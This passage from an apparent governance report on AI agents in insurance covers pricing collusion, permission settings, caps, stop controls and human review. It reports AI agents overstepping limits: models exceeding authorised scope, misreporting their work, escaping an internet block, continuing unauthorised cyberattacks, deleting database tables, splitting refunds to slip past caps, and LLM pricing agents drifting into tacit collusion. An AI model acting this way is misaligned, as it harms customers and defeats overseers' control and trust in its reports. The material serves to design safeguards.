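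Later work raised doubts that this would happen in real markets. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), the high prices disappeared when programs met rivals they had not trained with. The type of algorithm also matters. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports more collusion from simple Q-learning than from neural-network methods, although *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that neural-network methods reached collusion faster than Q-learning in some runs.

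#### Experiments with language models

Language models don't need a long training period in the market, which removes one of the main obstacles to using learning algorithms. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents based on GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds. Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that it cooperate. It could see both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round.

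The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One prompt repeated the profit goal and produced profits close to those of a monopoly. The other mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales, and it led to lower prices. The researchers also replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Those agents then raised their prices, which suggests that concern about price wars was part of the cause of the high prices. The main results held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

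These high prices depend heavily on which agents are competing and how many there are. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two agents with long-term goals charged 22% more than the competitive price. The increase fell to 10% when one agent cared only about short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's prices. It was 36% with three long-term agents, but only 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

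How a firm sets up its agent also affects pricing. Bichler and colleagues found that competing agents kept prices high when they set a price every round and saw the full history of rivals' prices. Agents that updated their pricing plan only every 25 rounds, using summaries of their own profits, moved towards the competitive price. A review of only the model and the prompt would therefore miss part of the risk.

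#### How far insurance resembles the experiments

None of these experiments simulated an insurance market. The insurance market closest to their conditions is probably UK car insurance, where Burning Cost (2026), a blog for insurance pricing specialists, estimates that price comparison websites account for over 80% of distribution. These sites reward small price cuts and make rivals' prices easy to see. The blog also claims that every major insurer has an algorithmic pricing engine, but such an engine may apply a fixed formula without learning from rivals.

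Insurance also differs from the experiments in ways that should make collusion harder. The sellers in the experiments knew their costs, while an insurer learns what a policy costs only after the claims come in. It also sets different prices for thousands of combinations of age, car and postcode. If a rival offers a driver a lower price, it may be undercutting, or it may consider her a safer driver. According to ASIC, some Australian insurers add random amounts to their prices to stop others from copying them.

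The risk also depends on how often prices change. An insurer that changed its prices daily would take about ten months to complete 300 rounds, and one that changed them monthly would take 25 years. US rate filings slow price changes further, although public filings also let rivals read each other's rate tables. A comparison site usually shows more than five insurers, which should help customers, but perhaps only two or three will insure a house that often floods. The risk is probably greatest in such small markets, if the insurers there let agents change prices often.

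Evidence from real markets is limited. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority cites a few studies, including some on online retail and German petrol stations, but none on insurance. According to Keppo and colleagues, profit margins in the German study rose only where all local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms.

According to the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), UK law prohibits agreements and coordinated practices between firms, and the regulator may also be able to act against harmful coordination without proving that the firms had an understanding. A more familiar danger for insurers is that a shared vendor's software uses one insurer's confidential data to recommend prices to another. Both could then be breaking the law and face fines of up to 10% of annual turnover. The CMA suggests testing how an agent responds to differently worded prompts and adding explicit instructions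 not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that such instructions can influence an agent, but an insurer can also limit how much it sees of rivals' prices and how often it changes its own.

### Comparing controls at release

An insurer can stop many of these errors when it releases a change, but each control catches different ones.

**The agent that prepares a change should not have permission to release it.** An approver who sees only the agent's summary, "renewals rise by 1%", would still approve the 1.10 error. She should see the old and new prices from the system that will charge customers, where a jump from £400 to £440 is obvious. The insurer's software should also block the release until it has a record of her approval. At one insurer in ASIC's review, lawyers were supposed to approve marketing materials, but the rule was poorly documented, and staff consulted the lawyers only when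 they noticed a problem.

**Automatic comparison.** Separate software can recalculate all 50,000 renewals from the filed or approved rates and stop the release if any price differs. This would catch both the 1.10 error and the swapped postcodes before anyone paid. Where no filing exists, the insurer needs its own copy of the approved rates that the agent can't edit. The comparison can't catch errors in the filed or approved rates, so if the agent also wrote 1.10 in the filing, the prices would match.

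**An insurer can release a change to a small share of customers first.** If it starts with 1% of renewals, the same error affects 500 customers and costs them £18,000 instead of £1.8 million. Staff could see the problem on the first day and refund everyone quickly. In the US, charging similar drivers different prices at random could violate the filed rates, so an insurer there might instead pause after the first day's renewals under the new rates.

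A small release is much less useful for testing changes to wording. If one customer in 100 has a bicycle stolen each year, 500 policies would produce about five thefts in a year, too few and too late to test the new clause. A small release could even make the loyalty tax look like a success, because profits would rise while few customers left. For price errors, the insurer should start with the automatic comparison, which costs little to run and works before customers pay anything. For changes to wording or pricing goals, a person needs to decide whether the change is fair before the insurer releases it to anyone.

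## Deciding what an agent may do without approval

An insurer may change its prices or policy wording only a few dozen times a year, so a person can approve every change. But it may update thousands of customer addresses and pay hundreds of small claims in a week, and an AI agent saves little work if someone has to approve each one. The insurer has to decide which actions the agent may take alone, and how to stop it from taking any others without approval.

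### List actions, not models

A model approved once as "safe for customer service" may not be safe for everything that job involves, because the same model can answer questions in one system and cancel policies in another, depending on its tools. Its abilities can also grow while the model stays the same. According to NAIC's minutes, Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators about tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave models ten times the computing budget for simulated cyberattacks, and their performance improved by 59% with no retraining. He concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment.

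The insurer should start by listing every action the agent's tools make possible, including those nobody expects it to take. Narrow tools keep the list short. If the agent operates a clerk's screen or sends raw commands to a database, the list has no clear end, and the insurer should replace those tools before going further.

The insurer then rates the consequence of each action, meaning how much harm one mistake could do and how many mistakes could happen before anyone notices. It also rates reversibility, meaning whether both the record and the customer's situation can be restored. Staff can reinstate a cancelled policy in a minute, but they can't undo a fine the driver received for driving without insurance.

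Some evidence supports giving reversibility this much weight. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) scored the riskiness of agents' actions on five features and found that irreversibility mattered most to the ranking. However, their formula multiplies the other features by irreversibility, so the result is partly due to the formula's design.

With both ratings, the insurer can choose one of four settings for each action:

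- **Read only:** the agent can see the data but can't change it.
- **Propose:** the agent prepares the action, and the software carries it out only after a person approves.
- **Act within limits:** the agent completes the action alone, up to a fixed amount or number.
- **Prohibited:** the agent has no permission for the action, even with approval.

An agent can usually take minor, reversible actions without approval, within limits. Serious actions that are hard to reverse need a person's approval, and the insurer should prohibit them if the agent has no routine need for them. The table applies these rules to an ordinary car or home insurer. Its settings are an untested starting point.

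| Action | If the agent gets it wrong | Can the insurer reverse it? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a policy | It may reveal another customer's details | Not once someone has seen them | Read only, one customer at a time |
| Change a phone number | Calls and texts reach the wrong person | Yes, if the system keeps the old number | Act within limits |
| Add a driver | The price or cover is wrong | Usually, with a corrected bill | Act within limits |
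| Remove a driver | A later accident may have no cover | Only until an accident | Propose |
| Change the bank account for payouts | Money may go to a thief | The record yes, the money rarely | Propose |
| Pay a claim of up to £500 | The insurer loses up to £500 | Only if the recipient returns the money | Act within limits |
| Refuse a claim | The customer may be unable to afford repairs | Later payment doesn't undo the delay | Propose |
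| Add a lasting fraud marker | Other insurers may turn the customer away | Not if they have already acted on it | Propose |
| Release new rates | Thousands of customers pay the wrong price | Refunds don't help those who left | Prohibited |
| Delete claims records | Staff can't handle open claims | Only with a usable backup | Prohibited |
| Cancel a policy | The customer has no cover | Only until she needs it | Propose |

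Opposite actions can need different approval settings. An agent may use the same tool to add and remove drivers, but only removing a driver can leave a family without cover. The insurer should split such a tool in two so that it can allow the agent to take one action without the other.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can change a customer's bank details and pay small claims could send a claim payment to a thief who has written a convincing email. The same can happen if one agent changes the details and another pays, so the insurer has to check combinations across all its agents. The table requires approval for changes to bank details, so agents can't complete both steps on their own.

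### AM Best's five factors

Imsirovic offered the regulators another way to judge how much control a use of AI needs. The slides that NAIC (2026) published list five factors, each with a question:

- Importance of the decision: how directly does the output affect a customer or the insurer's finances?
- Autonomy: does the system assist a person, inform a decision or carry it out?
- Explainability: can the insurer reconstruct why the system produced a result or took an action?
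- Speed of change: how quickly could drift or a vendor's update alter its behaviour?
- Third-party dependence: how much can the insurer test, audit and override without the vendor's help?

The action table already covers importance and autonomy, but explainability, speed of change and third-party dependence can justify a stricter setting for the same action. Suppose one insurer builds its own payments agent and tests every update, while another rents an agent from a vendor that changes the model without notice. The second insurer should let its agent only propose payments, or give it a much lower payment cap, until the vendor agrees to announce changes.

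The five factors have no weights, and the slides say their examples are not a checklist or a scoring tool, so two careful people could reach different answers. Reversibility is not one of the factors, although elsewhere in his talk Imsirovic treated it as a central question for agents.

His main example contrasts processing endorsements with paying claims. Automated processing of narrowly defined endorsements has high autonomy but a lower impact on customers and finances. There, he would ask whether the boundaries are clear, whether the system logs its actions, and whether the insurer can contain and reverse errors. An agent that routes and pays claims combines high autonomy with high impact, and the slides place it in the "most demanding governance zone", together with autonomous underwriting. Human override and firm limits on the agent's actions matter most in that zone.

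Some endorsements can do more harm than a small claim payment, as the example of the removed driver showed. AM Best's comparison is therefore useful for deciding which systems to examine first, but the action list is better for setting permissions.

### Limits outside the model

A setting in a table has no effect until software enforces it. That software should run outside the model, where the agent can't change it or override it by misreading an instruction.

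Each agent needs its own login, which no clerk or other agent shares. If an agent uses a clerk's login, the insurer may be unable to tell which of them made a change. Separate logins also let staff block the agent without locking out the clerk.

An agent's login should carry only the permissions its job requires, a principle known as least privilege. An agent that updates phone numbers needs to read one customer's contact details and edit one field, but it doesn't need access to claims. The access token in the PocketOS case carried more permissions than its job required.

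#### Caps on each payment and on the total

Suppose an agent may pay claims of up to £500 without approval. A fault makes it pay 300 invalid claims an hour at the full £500, and nobody notices for two hours. The insurer loses £300,000, although every payment was within the cap. If the software also limits the agent to £20,000 a day, the agent reaches that limit after 40 payments, about eight minutes after the fault begins. The software then blocks further payments, and the insurer loses £20,000 instead.

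If a £20,000 daily limit on payments resets at midnight, a fault that begins on Friday could cost £60,000 by Sunday night. Once the agent reaches the limit, payments should therefore stay blocked until a person has investigated. All copies of the agent have to share one limit, because ten copies with £20,000 each could lose £200,000 in a day. The limit also has to leave room for normal work. An agent that usually pays £12,000 a day would rarely reach £20,000, but after a storm it might do so by lunchtime, and a manager would need a quick way to raise the limit.

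An agent can stay under a cap on single payments by splitting a large one. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, tested this with customer refunds. The software blocked one $500 refund but let through ten $50 coupons, because each was too small to need a check. Chen fixed this by adding up what each customer receives over a period and checking the whole bundle before releasing any of it. An insurer would need a similar total for each customer and each claim.

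Caps can limit the number of policies an agent changes as well as the money involved. In the earlier renewal example, a bad instruction led the agent to remove young drivers from 3,200 policies in one night. A limit of 50 removals a night would have prevented nearly all of the harm.

#### Delays and stop controls

Delayed execution gives people time to catch an error before it takes effect. The insurer could hold the agent's payments during the day, compare the batch with a normal day's, and send the money the next morning. The comparison might catch all 40 invalid payments before the insurer loses any money. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works the same way. A delay helps only if somebody checks the pending actions, and it is unsuitable for some payments, such as hotel money for a family whose home has just flooded.

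A stop control halts the agent at once. It should disable the agent's login and cancel its waiting actions, because a message telling the agent to stop works only if the agent follows it. Someone also has to use the control quickly. In September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training got around a block on internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. In two and a half hours, the faulty payments agent would lose £375,000 with only the £500 cap.

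An insurer should name people who may stop an agent at any hour without asking anyone else, and have them practise doing it. AM Best, in its slides, asks for evidence of a tested kill switch. Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, compared the preparation to planning for the disappearance of a key employee. Staff need to know how to do the agent's work while it is off. Returning the records to a correct state, known as rollback, is a separate job.

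### The authority frontier

The £20,000 total covers only payments. Chen, who works in the insurance department of National Chengchi University in Taiwan, proposes a budget for every kind of risky action, including changes to records and deletions. Software gives each action a price, called a reserve, which is a cautious estimate of how much more the action could cost than a safe alternative. The agent has no login for the database or the payment system and can only submit proposals, which go through three steps:

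1. **Quote.** The software translates the proposal into a standard action, finds the safe alternative and calculates the reserve. Nothing changes yet.
2. **Bind.** If the reserve fits the remaining budget, the software sets that amount aside and issues a token, a signed permission for that exact action. If it doesn't fit, the software uses the safe alternative or escalates the case to a person.
3. **Commit.** Before carrying out the action, the software checks that the action, the rules and the relevant records are the same as at the quote. If anything has changed, the token is invalid.

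Suppose an agent gets a token to refund a driver who has cancelled her policy, and a clerk then reinstates it. Her record no longer matches the quote, so the software blocks the refund. The budget also shrinks by the full reserve even if the action turns out well, so the agent may run out of authority to act before it has caused any loss.

The safe alternative depends on the type of action. The software previews a change to a record instead of making it, and logs an irreversible deletion instead of carrying it out. It turns a large payment into a draft for human approval, and refers a commitment to an outsider, including an email to a customer, to a person. Reading data, adding new records and making small payments use none of the budget, which is how the ten coupons got through. Chen's authority frontier is a curve showing how much of the agent's requested authority the software releases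 at each budget size.

#### What the database experiments found

Chen first recorded what three language models proposed when nothing limited them. Each model attempted four database tasks, such as clearing out old data or making an urgent fix, 30 times each. Chen then replayed the same 360 sets of proposals with different budgets, so any difference in the results came from the budget, not the models.

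| Budget (in reserve units) | Average loss per run | Runs with a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | $0 | 0% |
| 5,750 | $153 | 0% |
| 6,250 | $227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | $947 | 53% |
| 8,000 | $948 | 53% |

Losses jump between budgets of 6,250 and 6,500 because deleting a table required a reserve of about 6,400. With a smaller budget the software blocked every deletion, and with a larger one the losses came close to the average of about $1,075 seen with no limits. A large enough budget allows a deletion whether or not it is a good idea, so an insurer that never wants an agent to delete claims records needs a prohibition that holds at any budget.

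In a second experiment, the models proposed actions live on a real database system. Chen ran each of two tasks five times with each model. With a budget of 500, the software prevented the full loss in all 30 runs. This was almost certain because the harmful actions were priced above 5,000, so it confirms that the gate worked as designed but not that its prices were right. With a budget of 6,500, two of the models deleted the table in all five runs of one task, while the third did so in only two. After a refusal, the models made between 1.0 and 2.4 further proposals on average.

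Chen calls the live test pilot-scale, and its dollar losses are based on assumptions in the experiment. Other tests used simulated refunds and records of retail and airline agents, but none involved insurance. The software also depends on correctly identifying what an action does. In one stress test, it misclassified a command to delete a table as an ordinary outside message, rated it 230 instead of 1,000, and let it through. Chen's correction covers only the command patterns in the test, which is another reason to avoid tools that accept raw commands. The design does not protect against someone stealing a login or bypassing the gate.

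### Agents with no binding authority

A simpler design gives the agent no binding authority, so it can prepare actions but never commit the insurer to anything. Allianz's Project Nemo works this way for payouts. Under this design, every "act within limits" entry in the action table would change to "propose".

This design doesn't require anyone to estimate what a wrong cancellation would cost, and nobody can weaken it by setting a budget too high. Those are strong advantages for an insurer new to agents. But safety depends almost entirely on the people who approve the drafts. If each of 1,000 daily requests takes three minutes to check properly, the insurer needs 50 hours of staff time a day. With less than that, customers wait longer or the checks become superficial.

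Blocking everything can also look safer than it is. Chen's refund simulation counts the wrongful denial of a legitimate refund as a loss, because otherwise software that never paid anyone would score best. Chen measured how often cases went to a person, but not how well people decided them, so the experiments can't show which design leads to fewer mistakes overall. Most insurers could reasonably use both designs, giving agents no binding authority over cancellations, refusals and fraud markers, and capped authority over small, frequent actions.

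### Instructions and GPT-6.1 Astra

An insurer could avoid much of this engineering by writing limits such as "never cancel a policy without asking" into the agent's instructions, but PocketOS's agent broke its written rules. Newer models might follow such rules more reliably, though there is reason not to count on it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex tasks with less human help, after it did worse than its predecessor in internal safety tests.

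Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). The model tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. In some tests it also misreported what it had done, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's account of its own work.

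According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. The same conflict could easily arise in insurance. Suppose an agent's refund tool returns an error, and the agent gives the customer a credit on her next bill instead. This helps if the error was a technical fault, but if the tool had reached its daily limit, the agent has bypassed that limit. The insurer should set one daily limit for refunds and credits combined.

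The earlier GPT-6 Astra had similar problems in simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it sometimes kept attacking targets after testers had explicitly told it that anything not listed was out of scope. In some cases it identified an action as out of scope in its reasoning but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or no rule explicitly forbade it. It completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that others use, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

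These figures don't show how often an AI agent handling insurance would break its rules, because the tests involved hacking, OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the model may have recognised that it was in a simulation. But a much lower failure rate would still matter to an insurer. If an agent processes 40,000 renewals a night and follows its instructions on 99.9% of them, it breaks them on 40 renewals every night. Instructions can't replace the software's limits, but they are worth writing because an agent that usually asks first will reach those limits less often.

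### What tight limits cost

An insurer that limits its agents too tightly may lose most of the savings it bought them for. Xu and colleagues raise this objection to making human review the default. They consider review reasonable for high-risk actions but expensive for everything else, and propose using it only when the expected loss it avoids is greater than its cost.

Suppose a review costs £4, 2% of payments are wrong, and reviewers catch three-quarters of the wrong ones. A review then saves 1.5% of the payment on average. That is £1.50 on a £100 payment, which is less than the review costs, but £75 on a £5,000 payment. The break-even point is about £267, so the insurer could let the agent pay smaller claims without approval and track their daily total in case many are wrong at once.

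Xu and colleagues tested their rule on 1,000 records of AI agents doing software work. It reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The actions were real, but the researchers assigned the losses using their own rules, and none of the work involved insurance. Their risk score was only moderately accurate. Given a failed run and a successful one, it would rate the failed run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An insurer would do better to base approval on facts it already knows, such as the amount and the type of action.

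The calculation also has to include harm to customers. Wrongly refusing a £3,000 claim saves the insurer £3,000, so a rule that counts only the insurer's losses would never send a refusal to a reviewer. The same applies to cancelling the policy of someone who is about to claim.

Chen's refund simulation suggests that limits can preserve much of an agent's benefit. With a moderate budget, the software released 63% of the agent's authority, with an average loss of $52. Releasing the remaining 37% raised the loss to $302, so that last portion accounted for about five-sixths of the total. A budget that released 77% led to a loss of $147, compared with $287 for a simple cap on each action that released about as much. Because the simulation had only five scenarios and used invented losses, the overall pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

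An insurer can start an agent with tight limits and relax them one action at a time. Imsirovic warned that companies often end up with a weak setup when a pilot works and more people start using it, but nobody updates the process around it. Raising an agent's cap from £500 to £2,000 should therefore need a recorded decision by a named person, just as it would for a new claims handler.

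## Making human review effective

Requiring a person to approve cancellations and refusals protects customers only if that person checks what they approve. Suppose an agent proposes to cancel a driver's policy because it matched her payment to someone else's account. A reviewer who opens the payment records will stop the cancellation, but one who reads only the agent's summary, "no premium received", will approve it. In either case, the insurer could truthfully say that a human is in the loop. According to NAIC's minutes, Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators that this is the most consistent answer he gets when he asks insurers about AI governance.

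### Four ways to review an agent's work

An insurer can have a person approve each action before the agent takes it, or review only the exceptions that the agent or its software escalates. Staff can also check a random sample of completed actions, or watch live totals such as payments per hour and step in when something looks wrong.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer needs six minutes to check an action properly and catches three-quarters of the errors among the actions they check. The agent escalates 5% of its actions, including 40 of the 100 errors.

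| Design | Staff time per day | Errors caught | When | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 1,000 hours | 75 | Before the action | Errors the reviewer overlooks |
| Review of exceptions | 50 hours | 30 | Before the action | Errors the agent doesn't escalate |
| Random 1% sample | 10 hours | About 1 | After the action | Nearly all individual errors |
| Supervision by one person day and night | 24 hours | None, unless they change the totals | During the process | Isolated errors |

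Having people approve every action would take 167 reviewers, each reviewing for six hours a day, so requiring approval makes sense only for rare or serious actions. Reviewing only exceptions catches eight times as many errors per hour of work, but that advantage depends on escalating the right cases. If an agent misreads "I'm thinking of leaving" as an instruction to cancel and shows no sign of doubt, no reviewer will see the case. Software outside the model should therefore escalate some cases by fixed rules, based on things like the type of action, the amount, or a name in the email that doesn't match the policy.

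A random sample includes cases the agent never escalated, so reviewers can use it to estimate how often the agent is wrong when it acts alone. It does little for individual customers.

Supervision works best against errors with a common cause, because these can appear in large numbers at once. If an agent normally removes 30 drivers a night, a person watching the count would notice 3,200 removals but would not notice one wrong cancellation. She also needs the authority to act. Imsirovic said of predictive models that a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence of control if it never leads to any changes, and the same is true for agents.

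These designs work well together. A car insurer could require human approval for cancellations and refusals, review exceptions among small payments, check a sample of all decisions, and keep someone on duty who can use the stop control.

### Fifty hours of review a day

The 50 hours in the table come from 500 escalated cases at six minutes each. If the insurer has four reviewers who can each spend six hours a day on this work, they have 24 hours in total, or less than three minutes a case.

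Most cases would get even less time than that average, because some take much longer. If 50 of the 500 are refused claims that take 20 minutes each, the other 450 get less than a minute each.

If the reviewers insist on six minutes per case, they finish 240 cases a day and the backlog grows by 260. After five days, 1,300 customers are waiting, and clearing the backlog would take more than another five days even if no new cases arrived. A manager under pressure might tell the agent to escalate only 240 cases a day. The agent would then decide 260 more cases a day alone, even though those cases are no safer than before.

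The insurer could hire five more reviewers, which would leave a little spare time on a normal day but not after a storm. Or it could slow the agent down by having the software pause new work whenever the queue exceeds one day of review. Four reviewers can handle the escalations from 4,800 actions a day, so this would cut the agent's speed by about half. The insurer should account for that when estimating the agent's savings.

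### Cigna's bulk denials

A lawsuit against Cigna, a large US health insurer, concerns a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The plaintiffs claim that it let Cigna's doctors deny payment in batches of hundreds or thousands, without opening patient files, when a treatment did not match preset criteria. They allege that in two months of 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

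At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, compared with 30,000 hours at six minutes each. The 1.2-second figure comes from a 2023 investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation. Courthouse News notes that ProPublica also reported that one doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken about 20 hours at that speed.

As the plaintiffs describe it, PxDx compared claims with fixed criteria and did not pursue a goal or choose its own next step, so it was not an AI agent. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is even an "algorithm". It admits using the process to speed up payment for common, low-cost tests and treatments and to determine whether some services were medically necessary, but it denies the allegations about batches and 1.2-second reviews. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly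 rejecting claims* reports that Cigna also called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that the lawsuits are based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works.

The court found that the insurance claims of three of the six original plaintiffs never went through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had said so in a sworn statement, the plaintiffs offered no evidence against it, and the judge dismissed those three people's legal claims about the system.

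On the legal question, the judge sided with the remaining plaintiffs. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors reviewed the claims and approved or denied them. The judge rejected the idea that the plans let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He reached a similar conclusion about a California law that reserves such denials for licensed professionals, and added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the system. At this stage he had to assume the allegations were true, so he did not decide how long the doctors really spent.

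Nobody has decided that yet. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). A second class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut. On 30 October 2026, the California plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). The parties proposed that Cigna respond by January 2027, and the court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

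The ruling already matters to insurers that plan to have people approve an AI agent's refusals, because where a contract or law requires a person to decide, a court may look at what that person did before clicking "approve".

### What examiners may ask about reviewers

The NAIC's draft supplement for examiners tries to separate real review from a formality. Version 7.0, whose adoption is unconfirmed, tells examiners to consider three things, in Legal 500's summary:

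- whether the reviewer has real authority to reverse, change or escalate a decision, and whether overrides happen and leave a record
- whether she has the experience and qualifications to judge how well the AI tool performs
- whether the review process supports effective oversight, and whether measures such as override and escalation rates can show that it works

Examiners would also ask for documents that support the insurer's answers. Many insurers may not have them ready, given how little documentation AM Best has seen.

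An insurer could formally meet the requirement to give reviewers authority and still discourage them from overriding the AI agent. If a reviewer has to explain each rejection to her manager but never an approval, she has a reason to approve. It would help to know how the insurer treats staff who override often, and whether reviewers have targets for cases closed per hour.

Reviewers need experience with both insurance work and the AI agent. An adjuster with 20 years in property claims can tell storm damage from rot, but she may not know that a language model can cite an inspection report that doesn't exist. She needs to see examples of the agent's typical mistakes before she starts reviewing its work.

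The guidance on process is the hardest to satisfy. Imsirovic suggested that reviewers need enough information, time and authority to question a result, and that an insurer should be able to show a case in which someone challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. Such a case shows that reviewers can override a result, but not how many errors they miss.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

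A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, centres on a dispute about reviewers' authority. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing her with about six million others in a database. The tool is predictive AI, not an AI agent, because it produces an estimate but takes no action.

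Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate sued in November 2023, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. The newsletter, which strongly criticizes insurers, also describes internal naviHealth documents with a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

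If that account is accurate, staff risked their jobs by disagreeing with the model, so the override rate would have been low whether the model was right or wrong.

UnitedHealth says the lawsuit has no merit. It says it uses nH Predict as a guide to what help a patient may need, not to make coverage decisions. It says those decisions depend on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

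The 90% error rate that press reports and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict is an alleged reversal rate on appeal. The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have checked the other 99,800, so the true error rate could be very low or very high. As in Michigan, the people who appeal may not be typical. Federal investigators found a 97% reversal rate for appealed denials of requests that naviHealth had processed, and that figure has the same limitation. Reviewing a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed would give a much better estimate of the error rate.

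In February 2025, a judge allowed the breach of contract claims to continue. In March 2026, another judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how it had built nH Predict and whether it had designed the tool to replace doctors. By October, the case was moving towards a decision on whether the plaintiffs can represent a larger group. The court has not decided whether UnitedHealth wrongly relied on the model.

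### Experiments on deferring to AI advice

Reviewers can approve wrong recommendations even when they have time and training and face no threat of discipline. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. The best experiments on it come from outside insurance.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Half received ordinary advice from a language model, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85% on average and the second about 73%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases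 fell by more than 20 percentage points.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast scans with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%.

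The amount of work it takes to disagree with an AI also seems to affect whether reviewers catch its errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People sceptical of AI found more errors than those who liked it. In many claims systems, approving takes one click, while rejecting means writing an explanation and redoing the work. An insurer could ask for a short reason in both cases and send the rework to someone else.

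None of these participants reviewed insurance cases, and the researchers gave them wrong advice far more often than a good agent would, so insurers would probably see different percentages. But rarer errors could make the problem worse, because a reviewer who has approved 200 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Staff had handled some of the cases in which Michigan wrongly accused people of fraud, which suggests that the problem also exists outside the laboratory.

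### What an override rate can and can't show

The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects. It is easy to measure, and version 7.0 mentions it as possible evidence that review works. The rate alone is poor evidence, because it depends on both how often the agent is wrong and how often the reviewer notices. Suppose two insurers each review 500 recommendations a day, and neither team ever rejects a correct one.

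| | Good agent, careful reviewers | Poor agent, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 11 | 50 |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 1 | 40 |

Both insurers would report the same 2% to an examiner, although one approves 40 times as many errors as the other. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because it may come from an agent that makes many mistakes or from reviewers who distrust the agent and reject its good recommendations.

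A change in the override rate is more informative. If overrides fall from 6% to 2% in a month when nobody updated the agent, the reviewers may be getting tired or learning that their manager wants approvals, but the insurer still needs a test to find out.

#### Planted errors

One such test is to plant errors. The insurer takes realistic cases, puts a known mistake into the agent's recommendation for each, and mixes the cases into the normal queue. Airport security does the same with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

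If the insurer plants 20 errors in a week, the careful reviewers should catch about 18 and the inattentive ones about four. Dividing each team's override rate by the share of planted errors it caught gives a rough estimate of how often the agent is wrong. The estimate is about 2.2% for the careful team (2% divided by 0.9) and 10% for the inattentive team (2% divided by 0.2). At six minutes each, the 20 cases take two hours to review.

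The software has to stop planted cases from taking effect, or a reviewer who misses one could cancel a real customer's policy. Planted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones, since even an inattentive team would catch a £50,000 payment for a broken window. Reviewers should know that the insurer plants errors, but not which cases contain them. They will probably accept the practice more readily if it leads to shorter queues and better screens instead of punishment.

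#### Blind second reviews

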